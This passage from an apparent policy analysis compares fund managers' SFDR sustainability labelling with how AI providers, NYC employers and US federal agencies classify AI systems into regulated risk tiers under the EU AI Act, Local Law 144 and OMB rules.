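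Much of the difference probably comes from the dates of the labels each study used. Abouarab and colleagues used the categories that funds reported for 31 December 2022, after much of the retreat from dark green, and Allcott and colleagues used those of March 2021. A fund that started as dark green and moved to light green in November 2022 is therefore light green in the first study and dark green in the second. Managers who had been cutting emissions had the best reason to keep the stricter label, so the dark-green group at the end of 2022 would look better even if the SFDR had changed nobody's behaviour.

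Other choices by Abouarab and colleagues make it harder to attribute their result to the labels. They date the effect from late 2019, when the EU published the regulation, more than a year before any fund had a category. A fund can also improve its score by attracting less money, without selling any polluting shares. And more than half of their comparison group consists of unclassified funds based in Australia or Switzerland, where other things may have changed. Their results are better evidence of what "dark green" had come to mean by the end of 2022 than of what the SFDR caused.

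### Why managers chose the lower category

The fund data cannot show why managers moved. For a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Classifying ESG funds under SFDR*, Ratamo (2025) interviewed nine Finnish professionals who help decide their firms' categories. Most described light green as the safe choice because the definition of a sustainable investment was unclear, the guidance kept changing, and a dark-green label that later proved wrong could lead to accusations of greenwashing. In one firm, sustainability staff proposed a category but compliance had the final say, and any doubt about a threshold counted against dark green.

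One portfolio manager said that the firm had written its own rules to stay ahead of the regulators and that "we sometimes under classify our products intentionally". Several interviewees found the Finnish supervisor stricter than the EU text seemed to require. Another manager had sold holdings in emerging markets because the companies did not publish enough data to prove they were sustainable, whatever their record. Interviewees also said that a portfolio limited to sustainable investments was hard to diversify, and that demand was weak from private investors who could not tell the categories apart.

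Nine interviews in one country cannot show how common these motives were, and managers have reason to present a downgrade as prudent. Still, the account fits the other evidence. Allcott and colleagues suggest that managers gave up labels that brought legal risk and little extra money, and most of the downgrades came just before managers had to put a figure in a standard document.

### Whether "gaming" is the right word

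A fund has gamed its category only if the label does not match how sustainable the fund is. Overall, the categories tracked other measures of sustainability, though loosely. According to Morningstar, more than 70% of dark-green funds had four or five Globes in late 2022, compared with 51% of light-green and 33% of ordinary funds. Allcott and colleagues found that the companies in ordinary funds' portfolios emitted an average of 194 tonnes per million dollars of revenue, compared with 151 for light-green funds and 133 for dark-green funds. But the groups overlapped heavily, and light-green funds had no better environmental ratings than ordinary ones.

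The dark-green labels of 2021 look mostly like honest misclassification, at least among the index funds. Their managers applied an undefined term generously, then corrected the labels when regulators narrowed its meaning. When the Dutch manager NN Investment Partners downgraded ten funds in 2022, it said that the new guidance had not existed when it first chose the category and that its investment process had not changed. Still, a manager that had put less than half of a fund into sustainable investments arguably should not have needed guidance to see that sustainability was not the fund's objective. Allcott and colleagues also cite Scheitza, Busch and Metzler (2022), who found that only 37% of dark-green funds met the requirements for having a real impact. Some overclaiming seems likely, but nobody has measured how much of it was deliberate.

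The upgrades to light green are harder to judge. A manager who excluded tobacco and coal to get a label that clients wanted was acting strategically, but the label was usually accurate because the law required very little. This was a weakness of the category, because managers do not need to misdescribe their funds if almost any fund can qualify with a few easy exclusions.

### What this predicts for AI providers

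AI providers may not correct themselves as fund managers did when they retreated from dark green. In late 2022, a fund manager who was unsure could choose the light green label, which cost less, required less paperwork and carried less risk of being accused of greenwashing. For an AI provider unsure whether its system is high-risk, the legally safest label is also the most expensive. The deliberate underclassification that the Finnish manager called prudent would breach the AI Act.

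The upgrades are a better guide to the AI Act filter because both the filter and the light-green label offer a favourable status on a loosely worded condition. If providers can meet that condition with a minor change, such as a nominal human review step, many will probably claim the status within the first year or so. Most of those claims may be defensible, so checking each one for dishonesty would miss the main problem, that the condition requires so little.

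AI providers are likely to correct their risk classifications in waves, as fund managers did with their green labels. Managers kept generous labels for more than a year after the Commission's first statement on dark-green funds, then changed hundreds of them in a few months as a disclosure deadline approached. The equivalent points under the AI Act are the final version of the Commission's classification guidelines and the start of the high-risk duties in December 2027. If many providers move to the stricter tier then, authorities should not take this as proof that they had been cheating. Fining every provider that corrects its classification will discourage others from correcting theirs.

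Changes of category may also be closely linked. One doubt about climate benchmarks affected well over a hundred index funds at once. AI products share components and legal advice, so a single ruling on, say, software that summarises job interviews could change the tier of every product that relied on the same argument. An authority can therefore choose cases whose outcome will settle many others.

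Pressure from buyers will probably do little to prevent gaming of AI risk tiers. Downgraded funds had no measurable loss of inflows, and most investors in the experiment did not know what the categories meant. Companies that buy AI systems should understand risk tiers better than private investors understand Article 9, but they may prefer systems in a lower tier.

Supervisors of AI will also have less information. Morningstar could count the 696 upgrades because managers had to state each fund's green category in a prospectus. Providers who place their AI systems outside the listed areas register nothing, so nobody could count the equivalent among them.

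## Letting AI providers decide whether their system is high-risk

An AI provider must work through a series of legal tests before it puts a system on the EU market, whereas a fund manager picking a green category had one loose definition to interpret. The provider first checks whether its software counts as AI and whether the AI Act bans the use. It then asks whether the system is high-risk, either as part of a regulated product or because Annex III lists its use. Even if Annex III lists the use, the provider can declare the system exempt under the Act's filter.

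The fullest guide to these questions is the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Only the draft had appeared by early December, so any detail below may still change. Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), both expect national authorities to start from the Commission's reading anyway. A provider that departs from that reading will need a written justification.

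### Systems inside regulated products

For AI in a regulated product such as a lift, the hard question is usually whether the AI is a safety component. Under the definition that European Union legislators adopted in 2026, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose, so its wording can affect the classification, but the failure test limits that effect. For example, a lift maker might describe its door sensor as a convenience feature, but the sensor is still a safety component if a fault would let the doors close on a passenger.

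Legislators also took out products that need a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

A product classed as high-risk by this route may still avoid outside inspection. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option when a product contains high-risk AI, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The only standard the European Parliament recorded covers quality management, which is a separate duty. Unless the necessary standards or specifications arrive before the product rules start in August 2028, no manufacturer will be able to use the option.

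### Listed uses and the wording of a purpose

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named under each area count. The provider compares the system's intended purpose with this list. Sales materials help define that purpose, so an authority can hold a company to the claims in its brochure as well as those in its manual.

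Small differences in a system's purpose can decide its tier. A credit-scoring system is high-risk if it evaluates people, but not if it assesses only companies' accounts. The European Commission counts sole traders as people, yet one of its examples excludes from the high-risk tier a tool that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. A lender's software supplier could therefore avoid that tier by restricting the tool's inputs, although a refused loan would still hurt the same person.

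A system's classification can depend as much on whose behalf it is used as on the data it processes. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, so the Commission leaves its system out of the law-enforcement category. Similar software could fall within that category if a police force had outsourced the work to the firm.

Providers can lawfully limit the uses they intend for a system. This becomes gaming when the documents describe a narrower product than the one on sale. An authority can test for this by checking whether the provider's materials are consistent. In its draft, the European Commission asks providers to describe any limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. For example, a manual that excludes recruitment is weak evidence of the system's intended use if the sales team demonstrates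 the product on CVs.

### The filter and its four conditions

The AI Act's filter, which lets providers conclude that their system is not high-risk, applies only to listed uses, so the maker of a safety component cannot rely on it. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions.

| Condition | Can qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents in a case as "useful" or "less useful" |
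| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

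The condition on patterns is the least restrictive. An official may reverse an earlier decision after seeing the software's comparison, as long as they review the case properly and recheck the original evidence. The software must explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

The European Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says that a system meeting a condition needs no separate risk assessment and may qualify even if some risk remains. This is hard to reconcile with its position that providers must read the conditions in light of a general requirement in Article 6(3) that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

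The Commission suggests that software that spots incomplete visa forms and returns them to the applicant could be performing a narrow procedural task. But if the software wrongly returns a complete form, the applicant may miss a deadline. A provider would naturally cite the Commission's suggestion, while a lawyer for the applicant would cite the risk of a missed deadline.

A system that profiles people remains high-risk whatever condition it meets. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Customs software that assesses the risk of a shipment does not profile anyone. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling either, since it may involve no judgement or prediction.

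The profiling bar can apply because a system profiles people the provider was not thinking about. The Commission describes a tool that compares hiring decisions with a company's past pattern. The tool could meet the third condition, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling, so it is high-risk. For a supervisor, the profiling bar is the most useful part of the filter because it depends largely on what the software does with personal data. A provider can easily call a task "preparatory", but it is harder to deny that the software gives a score to a named person.

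### The written assessment and the register

A provider that uses the filter must write down its reasons before it sells the system. The European Commission expects the document to cover the system's intended purpose, why it falls under a listed use, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile people. An authority can ask for the document at any time. It can also reclassify the system and fine a provider that mislabelled it to escape the rules. Until an authority reclassifies the system, the declaration exempts both the provider and its deployers from the high-risk duties.

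In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempted systems in the EU database and keeping only the written assessment. Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal. In the final regulation, they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and left the duty in Article 49 unchanged. They did shorten the registration form, by deleting points 7 and 9 from the information required in Annex VIII, Section B.

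Point 7 was a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and point 9 was the list of member states where the provider sells the system. The remaining points cover the identity of the provider and the system, the system's intended purpose, the condition the provider relies on, and whether the system is still on the market. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

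A journalist or a rejected applicant will therefore be able to see that a company claims its system performs a "preparatory task", but not the company's reasons. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but they can no longer skim the summaries for weak arguments or arguments copied between companies. The register will also not show an authority in Portugal which exempted systems are on sale there.

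The remaining information is enough to count exemption claims by condition and by type of use, and to compare each system's stated purpose with the provider's advertising. The European Commission also encourages organisations buying an AI system to look up its exemption. The register will still give too favourable a picture, because a firm with a doubtful case can stay out of it by claiming that the list of high-risk uses never covered its system.

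### Routes the Commission wants to close

Much of the draft deals with manoeuvres that Yew and colleagues predicted, including adding empty disclaimers and describing a tool as general-purpose. The European Commission treats a tool offered for every purpose as also intended for high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

That last phrase may be open to challenge. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and deals separately with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. A provider could argue that the Commission has added foreseeability to a test that legislators based on the provider's own words. Even if the draft's reading survives, the maker of a general assistant can still stay out of the tier, though it would have to exclude recruitment consistently in every document and demonstration.

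Providers may also try to avoid the high-risk tier by adding a human reviewer and arguing that a person makes the decision. The European Commission rejects this argument because human involvement does not change what the system is for, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Human involvement can count only as evidence that the software's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

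One example is a background-check system that labels job applicants as low, medium or high risk. On paper, a caseworker reviews each file, but in high-volume hiring the employer may reject the "high risk" applicants before anyone opens their files. The Commission classifies the system as high-risk. If authorities follow this reading, adding a nominal review step will not exempt a system from high-risk status as easily as excluding tobacco qualified light-green funds for Article 8 of the EU's sustainable finance disclosure rules.

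A provider could also split its product, for example into one module that extracts data from CVs, another that compares the data with a job description, and a third that displays the results. The extraction module might pass the filter if the provider sold it alone. But the Commission assesses the modules as one system when together they influence a decision about a person, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that work through linked actions. According to the law firm Freshfields, this leaves a limited carve-out for components that are "genuinely separable" and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

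This works best when one company supplies all the modules. If an employer buys the extraction tool from one firm and a general-purpose model from another and connects them itself, each supplier can truthfully say that its own product does not rank anyone. The employer may then have become the provider of a high-risk system, possibly without knowing it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

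### One CV tool, described two ways

Suppose a company sells software to employers that receive hundreds of applications for each vacancy, and advertises it as a way to rank candidates. The software compares each CV with the job description, scores it from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter the top 20.

Annex III lists analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers software that scores job applicants. The software meets none of the four conditions for exemption. Scoring is a value judgement, so it is not a narrow procedural task. No person has yet assessed the applicants, so there is no finished work to improve or compare. Scoring each applicant is an evaluation, which is more than preparation. The software also profiles people, because it uses personal data to judge how well they would do a job. It is therefore high-risk, and the European Commission reaches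 the same conclusion about a nearly identical tool whose users can override every ranking.

The company then rewrites the brochure to describe the software's task as "preparatory sorting". The software now hides the scores and places CVs in two folders, "review first" and "review later", and the company adds to its terms of service that a recruiter makes every decision. This version is also high-risk under the draft, because the Commission treats prioritising some applicants as a form of evaluation and lists categories such as "high fit" and "low fit" alongside numerical scores. A recruiter who fills the vacancy from the first folder may never open the second. The model also still evaluates each applicant to choose a folder, so the profiling bar would apply even if the sorting counted as preparatory.

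To reach the lower tier, the company must change what the software does. In a third version, the software only extracts employers, dates and degrees from the CVs and puts them into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission lists this use as exempt, although it describes the task as narrow and procedural while citing the provision on preparatory tasks. The company must still write its assessment and register the system, but this costs far less than meeting the full duties. The avoidance is lawful because the product no longer grades anyone.

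The difference between the exempt database and a high-risk tool is smaller than it looks. Another of the Commission's high-risk examples is a sourcing tool that returns a shortlist based on criteria recruiters type in, such as years of experience and technical skills. A recruiter can do much the same with a searchable database.

The most workable distinction is probably whether the AI decides who matches. If the model only fills in the fields, and an ordinary query returns every CV containing the chosen terms in order of arrival, the exemption seems right. If the model infers skills the applicant never mentioned, or sorts the results by relevance, it is evaluating candidates. Gaming of this entry is most likely with "smart search" products, and an authority would have to test the product to tell whether it extracts information or evaluates candidates. Plain extraction can also do harm, since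 an applicant whose degree the software misreads will be missing from the search results, but the Commission accepts some remaining risk.

Other hiring tools in the draft show how finely the Commission cuts:

| Tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a job description from skills a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Chooses the required skills itself | High-risk | Affects who can succeed |
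| Confirms bar membership in an official registry | Exempt | Yes-or-no fact |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Sends personalised acknowledgement emails | Exempt | No effect on selection |
| Flags discriminatory wording in adverts | Not a listed use | Does not recruit or select |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV | Not a listed use | The applicant controls it |

### Honest mistakes

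Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people without legal training handle these questions. They turned the Act's tests into a web tool that led users through a decision tree and gave them definitions, examples and an expert to contact. All 78 participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees. The company is unnamed in the paper, but all three researchers list an affiliation with Siemens.

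In the first phase, 11 employees each classified a real AI project while sharing their screens with the research team. The projects included video analysis that detects fights on trains and software that controls heating in buildings. Participants struggled with the definition of an AI system and especially with "safety component", which has a different meaning in EU machinery law. An engineer who knows the machinery definition can misapply the AI Act's without noticing. Participants also struggled to tell whether any of the 20 product laws then listed in Annex I required a third-party assessment. Half of the ten who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help.

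Another 67 employees then used the tool alone. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the one about product law. Users rated access to an expert very highly, but only about 9% clicked the button to get it. They used the definitions and examples far more often, which supports the Commission's decision to include many examples in its draft.

Schnitzer and colleagues saw several participants misread a term and classify their system wrongly, but they did not publish an error rate. They also did not measure gaming. Participants were trying out a research tool and gained nothing from a lower-risk classification, so the study shows only that people trying to classify correctly can make mistakes. All of them came from one large company, and the researchers collected the data before the Commission issued any guidelines and before legislators rewrote the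 definition of a safety component. However, participants worked without their company's lawyers, as staff in a small firm often would.

The direction of a company's classification errors could help a supervisor tell confusion from gaming. When the tool asked about banned practices, several participants imagined how someone might misuse their system instead of considering its intended use, and this often led them to the wrong answer. Such mistakes put a system in a stricter tier than it belongs in, while gaming puts it in a lighter one. If a company has classified 50 systems and made errors in both directions, confusion is the more likely explanation, but if every error put a system in a lighter tier, the authority has a reason to look further, though not proof of gaming.

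Specialists had trouble classifying AI systems under the draft Act. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, applied the draft to 106 AI systems used in companies. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. These percentages are out of date because legislators later settled the filter and the list of high-risk uses. Nobody has published a comparable count under the current text.

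### The dispute over self-grading

The Commission's 2021 proposal classed every listed use as high-risk. During the 2023 negotiations, Parliament suggested letting a provider opt out by notifying the national authority, which would have three months to object. The final Act kept the opt-out but dropped the objection period.

In September 2023, more than 100 civil-society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, had objected in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* that the change would let companies subject to the law decide whether it applied to them. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities argued against the Commission's plan to abolish registration, warning that without a public entry, providers would have more reason to claim the exemption when they did not deserve it.

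Those who think the high-risk class is too wide point out that, without the filter, software that schedules interviews would need the same risk management and conformity assessment as software that rejects applicants. The European Union legislators who shortened the registration form reasoned that exempted systems pose no significant risk, so the paperwork should be proportionate. The provider of an AI tool that thanks people for their applications still has to write a legal assessment and register the tool.

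Both arguments have merit because they address different questions. The examples in the draft make a strong case for some kind of filter, but they do not show that providers will apply it correctly. The claim that exempted systems pose no significant risk assumes that providers will do so. The Commission's case for abolishing registration was weaker, since its own staff had put the cost at about €100 per system. Registration is the only public record of a decision that can save the provider tens of thousands of euros.

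Parliament's objection period would have addressed much of the critics' concern, but it would have needed staff. An authority that received 2,000 notifications a year and spent one working day on each would need nine or ten people for that alone, and many countries were late in setting up an authority. With so few inspectors, authorities would probably do better to let systems go on sale and check a sample from the register. That sample would be easier to choose if legislators had kept the summary of grounds.

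### When legislators move the line

A system's tier can also change without any action by the provider. The 2026 amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products under Section B laws. For example, the maker of a factory robot that uses AI to stop its arm when a worker comes close will now follow machinery law instead of the AI Act, although neither the robot nor the danger it poses has changed.

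European Union legislators said they wanted to remove overlaps while keeping a consistent level of protection. They told the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation in time for 2 August 2028. These must cover the AI Act's technical requirements, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reporting, but the list does not include deployers' duties. The AI Act's fines do not carry over to machinery either, so a robot maker that mislabels a safety component will face whatever penalties apply under machinery law.

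Industry groups such as DIGITALEUROPE had complained about the double burden. A firm with enough influence can lobby to change the law instead of relabelling its product, and lobbying carries no risk of a fine.

The rules may change again. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws protect people well enough that the AI Act's duties can be limited. It also reviews the listed uses every year, and under certain conditions it can add or remove them and alter the filter. A sudden drop in the number of high-risk systems may therefore result from a rule change rather than from dishonest classification by providers. To tell which, an authority needs to know which version of the rules each provider applied, and the provider's written assessment is the natural place to record this.

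## How organisations have labelled their AI where rules already apply

Employers in New York City and government agencies in the United States and Canada already have to decide whether their own AI falls in a regulated category. Their choices are the closest evidence of how firms might behave under the AI Act. The New York employers are mostly private companies that lease hiring software. The agencies face no fines and have no competitors, but a lower-risk label still saves them staff time and can let them keep a tool they would otherwise have to switch off.

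### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, regulates software that screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor compare its results across sexes and races every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The law applies only if the employer uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the employer decides whether its use meets that test.

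The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tried to make the phrase more precise. According to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

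The law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35% and experience 25%. If the employer swaps the first two weights, the law no longer applies, although the same software still scores every applicant. Most recruiters do not work from written weights. A recruiter who glances at a score before reading a CV may not know how much the score affected the decision, and an inspector has even less information.

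In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers had complied. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The 391 employers came mainly from lists of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

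The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Only the employers know whether they used a tool that the law covers, so the compliance rate is unknown. It would be about 5% if all 267 did, about 10% if half did, and 100% if only the 14 that published audits did.

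Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why an outsider might find no audit or notice from an employer. The employer may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may be keeping an unfavourable audit private. Or it may have complied in a way the students could not see, by emailing its notices or by posting the documents somewhere obscure. Some of these reasons are lawful and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell them apart, a condition the paper calls "null compliance". A missing audit therefore does not show either that an employer broke the law or that the law does not apply to it.

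Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs because of the law, which is lawful avoidance that legislators may welcome. The 23 may all have been right, though employers with something to hide had little reason to reply.

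Some employers were confused about whether their tools were covered. One posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, apparently believing that this exempted them, although a tool can also qualify under either of the other two tests.

### Reasons to hide an audit

Publishing an audit can cost an employer far more than paying for one. The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so an employer that publishes a lower figure gives evidence to potential plaintiffs.

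The city's fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost more. Because accepting the stricter label might attract such lawsuits, a rational employer could prefer the fine.

There is some evidence that employers reasoned this way. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. An employer that withholds an audit it knows the law requires is breaking the law, but the vague definition makes it hard for an observer to tell that employer from one the law does not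 cover.

A larger collection suggests that many employers were willing to publish unfavourable results. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The findings from the two collections are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

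Reported ratios can also make a tool look fairer than it is. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Under the extreme assumption that the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if they resembled the applicants whose details were known.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of it may not score or rank anyone, so the gap does not measure evasion. Renewals are more informative, because employers must repeat the audit every year and only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by one from 2024. Some of the other 12 renewals may not yet have been due when the search ended, and some employers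 may have dropped their tools. The remaining employers either failed to repeat a required audit or decided that the requirement had never applied to them, and the public record does not show which.

### What the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company may account for several of them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

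*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department chose the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company it reviewed had therefore already acted as though the law applied. The comparison of one problem with 17 shows how poorly the city checked the employers that came forward, but gives no information about those that had classified themselves as outside the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but how the department chose the companies is not a matter of their opinion.

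Complaints could not fill the gap. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a well-run hotline would be of limited use, because rejected applicants cannot see how much weight the employer gave to a score.

In its reply, the department said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had not looked where such evidence would be. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate proactively but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had described the law as giving it no such power.

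There is strong evidence of weak enforcement in New York. The evidence also shows confusion about the definition and suggests that bad audits were probably concealed, but it cannot show how many employers knowingly chose a false label. Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any system that produces a score or ranking of job seekers, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. The test would then no longer depend on the weight given to a score, which is the easiest fact to manipulate. The profiling bar in the AI Act filter works in much the same way.

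The city has a similar problem with its own software. City agencies report their own AI tools and undergo some risk assessments only if they volunteer, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), a news report on a follow-up audit. The city documented a record number of tools in March 2026 but still had no complete inventory.

### The rule for US federal agencies

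US federal agencies publish a yearly list of their AI uses that shows which ones they consider risky. Outsiders can therefore work out what share of the reported uses is considered risky, which they cannot do in New York because the total is unknown. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

The current rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum by Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An AI use is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such uses, assess their effects, monitor them and, where appropriate, offer people an appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to do this or stop using the AI.

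The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and making decisions on benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The officer must show the explanation to OMB on request, and the agency must publish a summary. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

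The presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can cite that phrase either to rebut the presumption or to argue that it never arose. An agency that argues it never arose does not have to explain itself, so any count of rebutted presumptions will miss some of the uses that agencies excluded on this ground.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report their safeguards only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Vought's memorandum also exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. An agency can therefore escape scrutiny by changing how it labels a use's risk or its stage of development.

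### What the agencies chose

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories. Agencies marked 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, they marked 351, or 16.5%, under President Biden's equivalent labels. Part of the fall in share reflects better reporting by NASA, which listed 425 uses, almost all of them research, up from 18 the year before. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%.

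Agencies put another 110 uses in a separate category for those presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Together with the 445 high-impact uses, that makes 555 that either met the definition or fell in a presumed category. Agencies decided that about a fifth of these were not high-impact.

The shares vary widely between agencies. The counts below come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally of OMB's file.

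| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Differences in mission explain some of this, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while Health and Human Services (HHS) mostly funds, regulates and insures care. But Veterans Affairs also seems to interpret the definition broadly. Government Executive (2026) lists a call-centre voicebot among the department's high-impact uses. An agency that labels a voicebot high-impact is probably not applying the same test as one that finds two high-impact uses among 447.

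Brookings also tracked more than 1,000 individual uses from one year to the next, matching them by agency and name. Of those that had a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses gained a label. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Brookings treats "a principal basis" as a change from the Biden-era test, which covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes. But the government technology news site FedScoop reports in *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* that both administrations' definitions relied on that phrase. If so, the change in the rules explains fewer of the downgrades than it first appears to. Also, 85% of the labels were kept, which is evidence against a wholesale attempt to escape the rules.

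Experts disagree about how the phrase affects officials who apply it honestly. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings calls the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, thinks it confuses some officials and offers others a loophole. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. That test would also catch many trivial uses, so it would need something like the AI Act filter to exclude them.

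### One use, described two ways

HHS removed the risk label from every AI use it had flagged in 2024 and still listed in 2025. One of these helped staff handle reports about the safety of children released from government care. The 2024 entry described an AI that would recommend which reports to handle first. A very similar 2025 entry describes an AI that extracts data from the reports and checks that they are complete, with no mention of prioritising them. HHS declared that this use was presumed high-impact but was not actually high-impact.

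As with the CV tool that stops ranking applicants, the new label is accurate only if HHS removed the ranking function and did not just rewrite the entry. The inventory does not show whether HHS removed the function, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that the published justifications are only two sentences long.

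Another HHS plan would use AI to score essays from applicants for nursing scholarships. The agency flagged the plan in 2024 but listed it in 2025 as neither high-impact nor presumed to be, so it did not have to explain a determination that the plan was not high-impact. The AI would make the "first cut at scoring", which looks close to being a principal basis for deciding who receives a scholarship.

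### Changes around the deadline

Several agencies changed their labels as the deadline of 3 April 2026 passed. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records-management system, and the Energy Department removed it from two deployed versions of Microsoft's Copilot office assistant.

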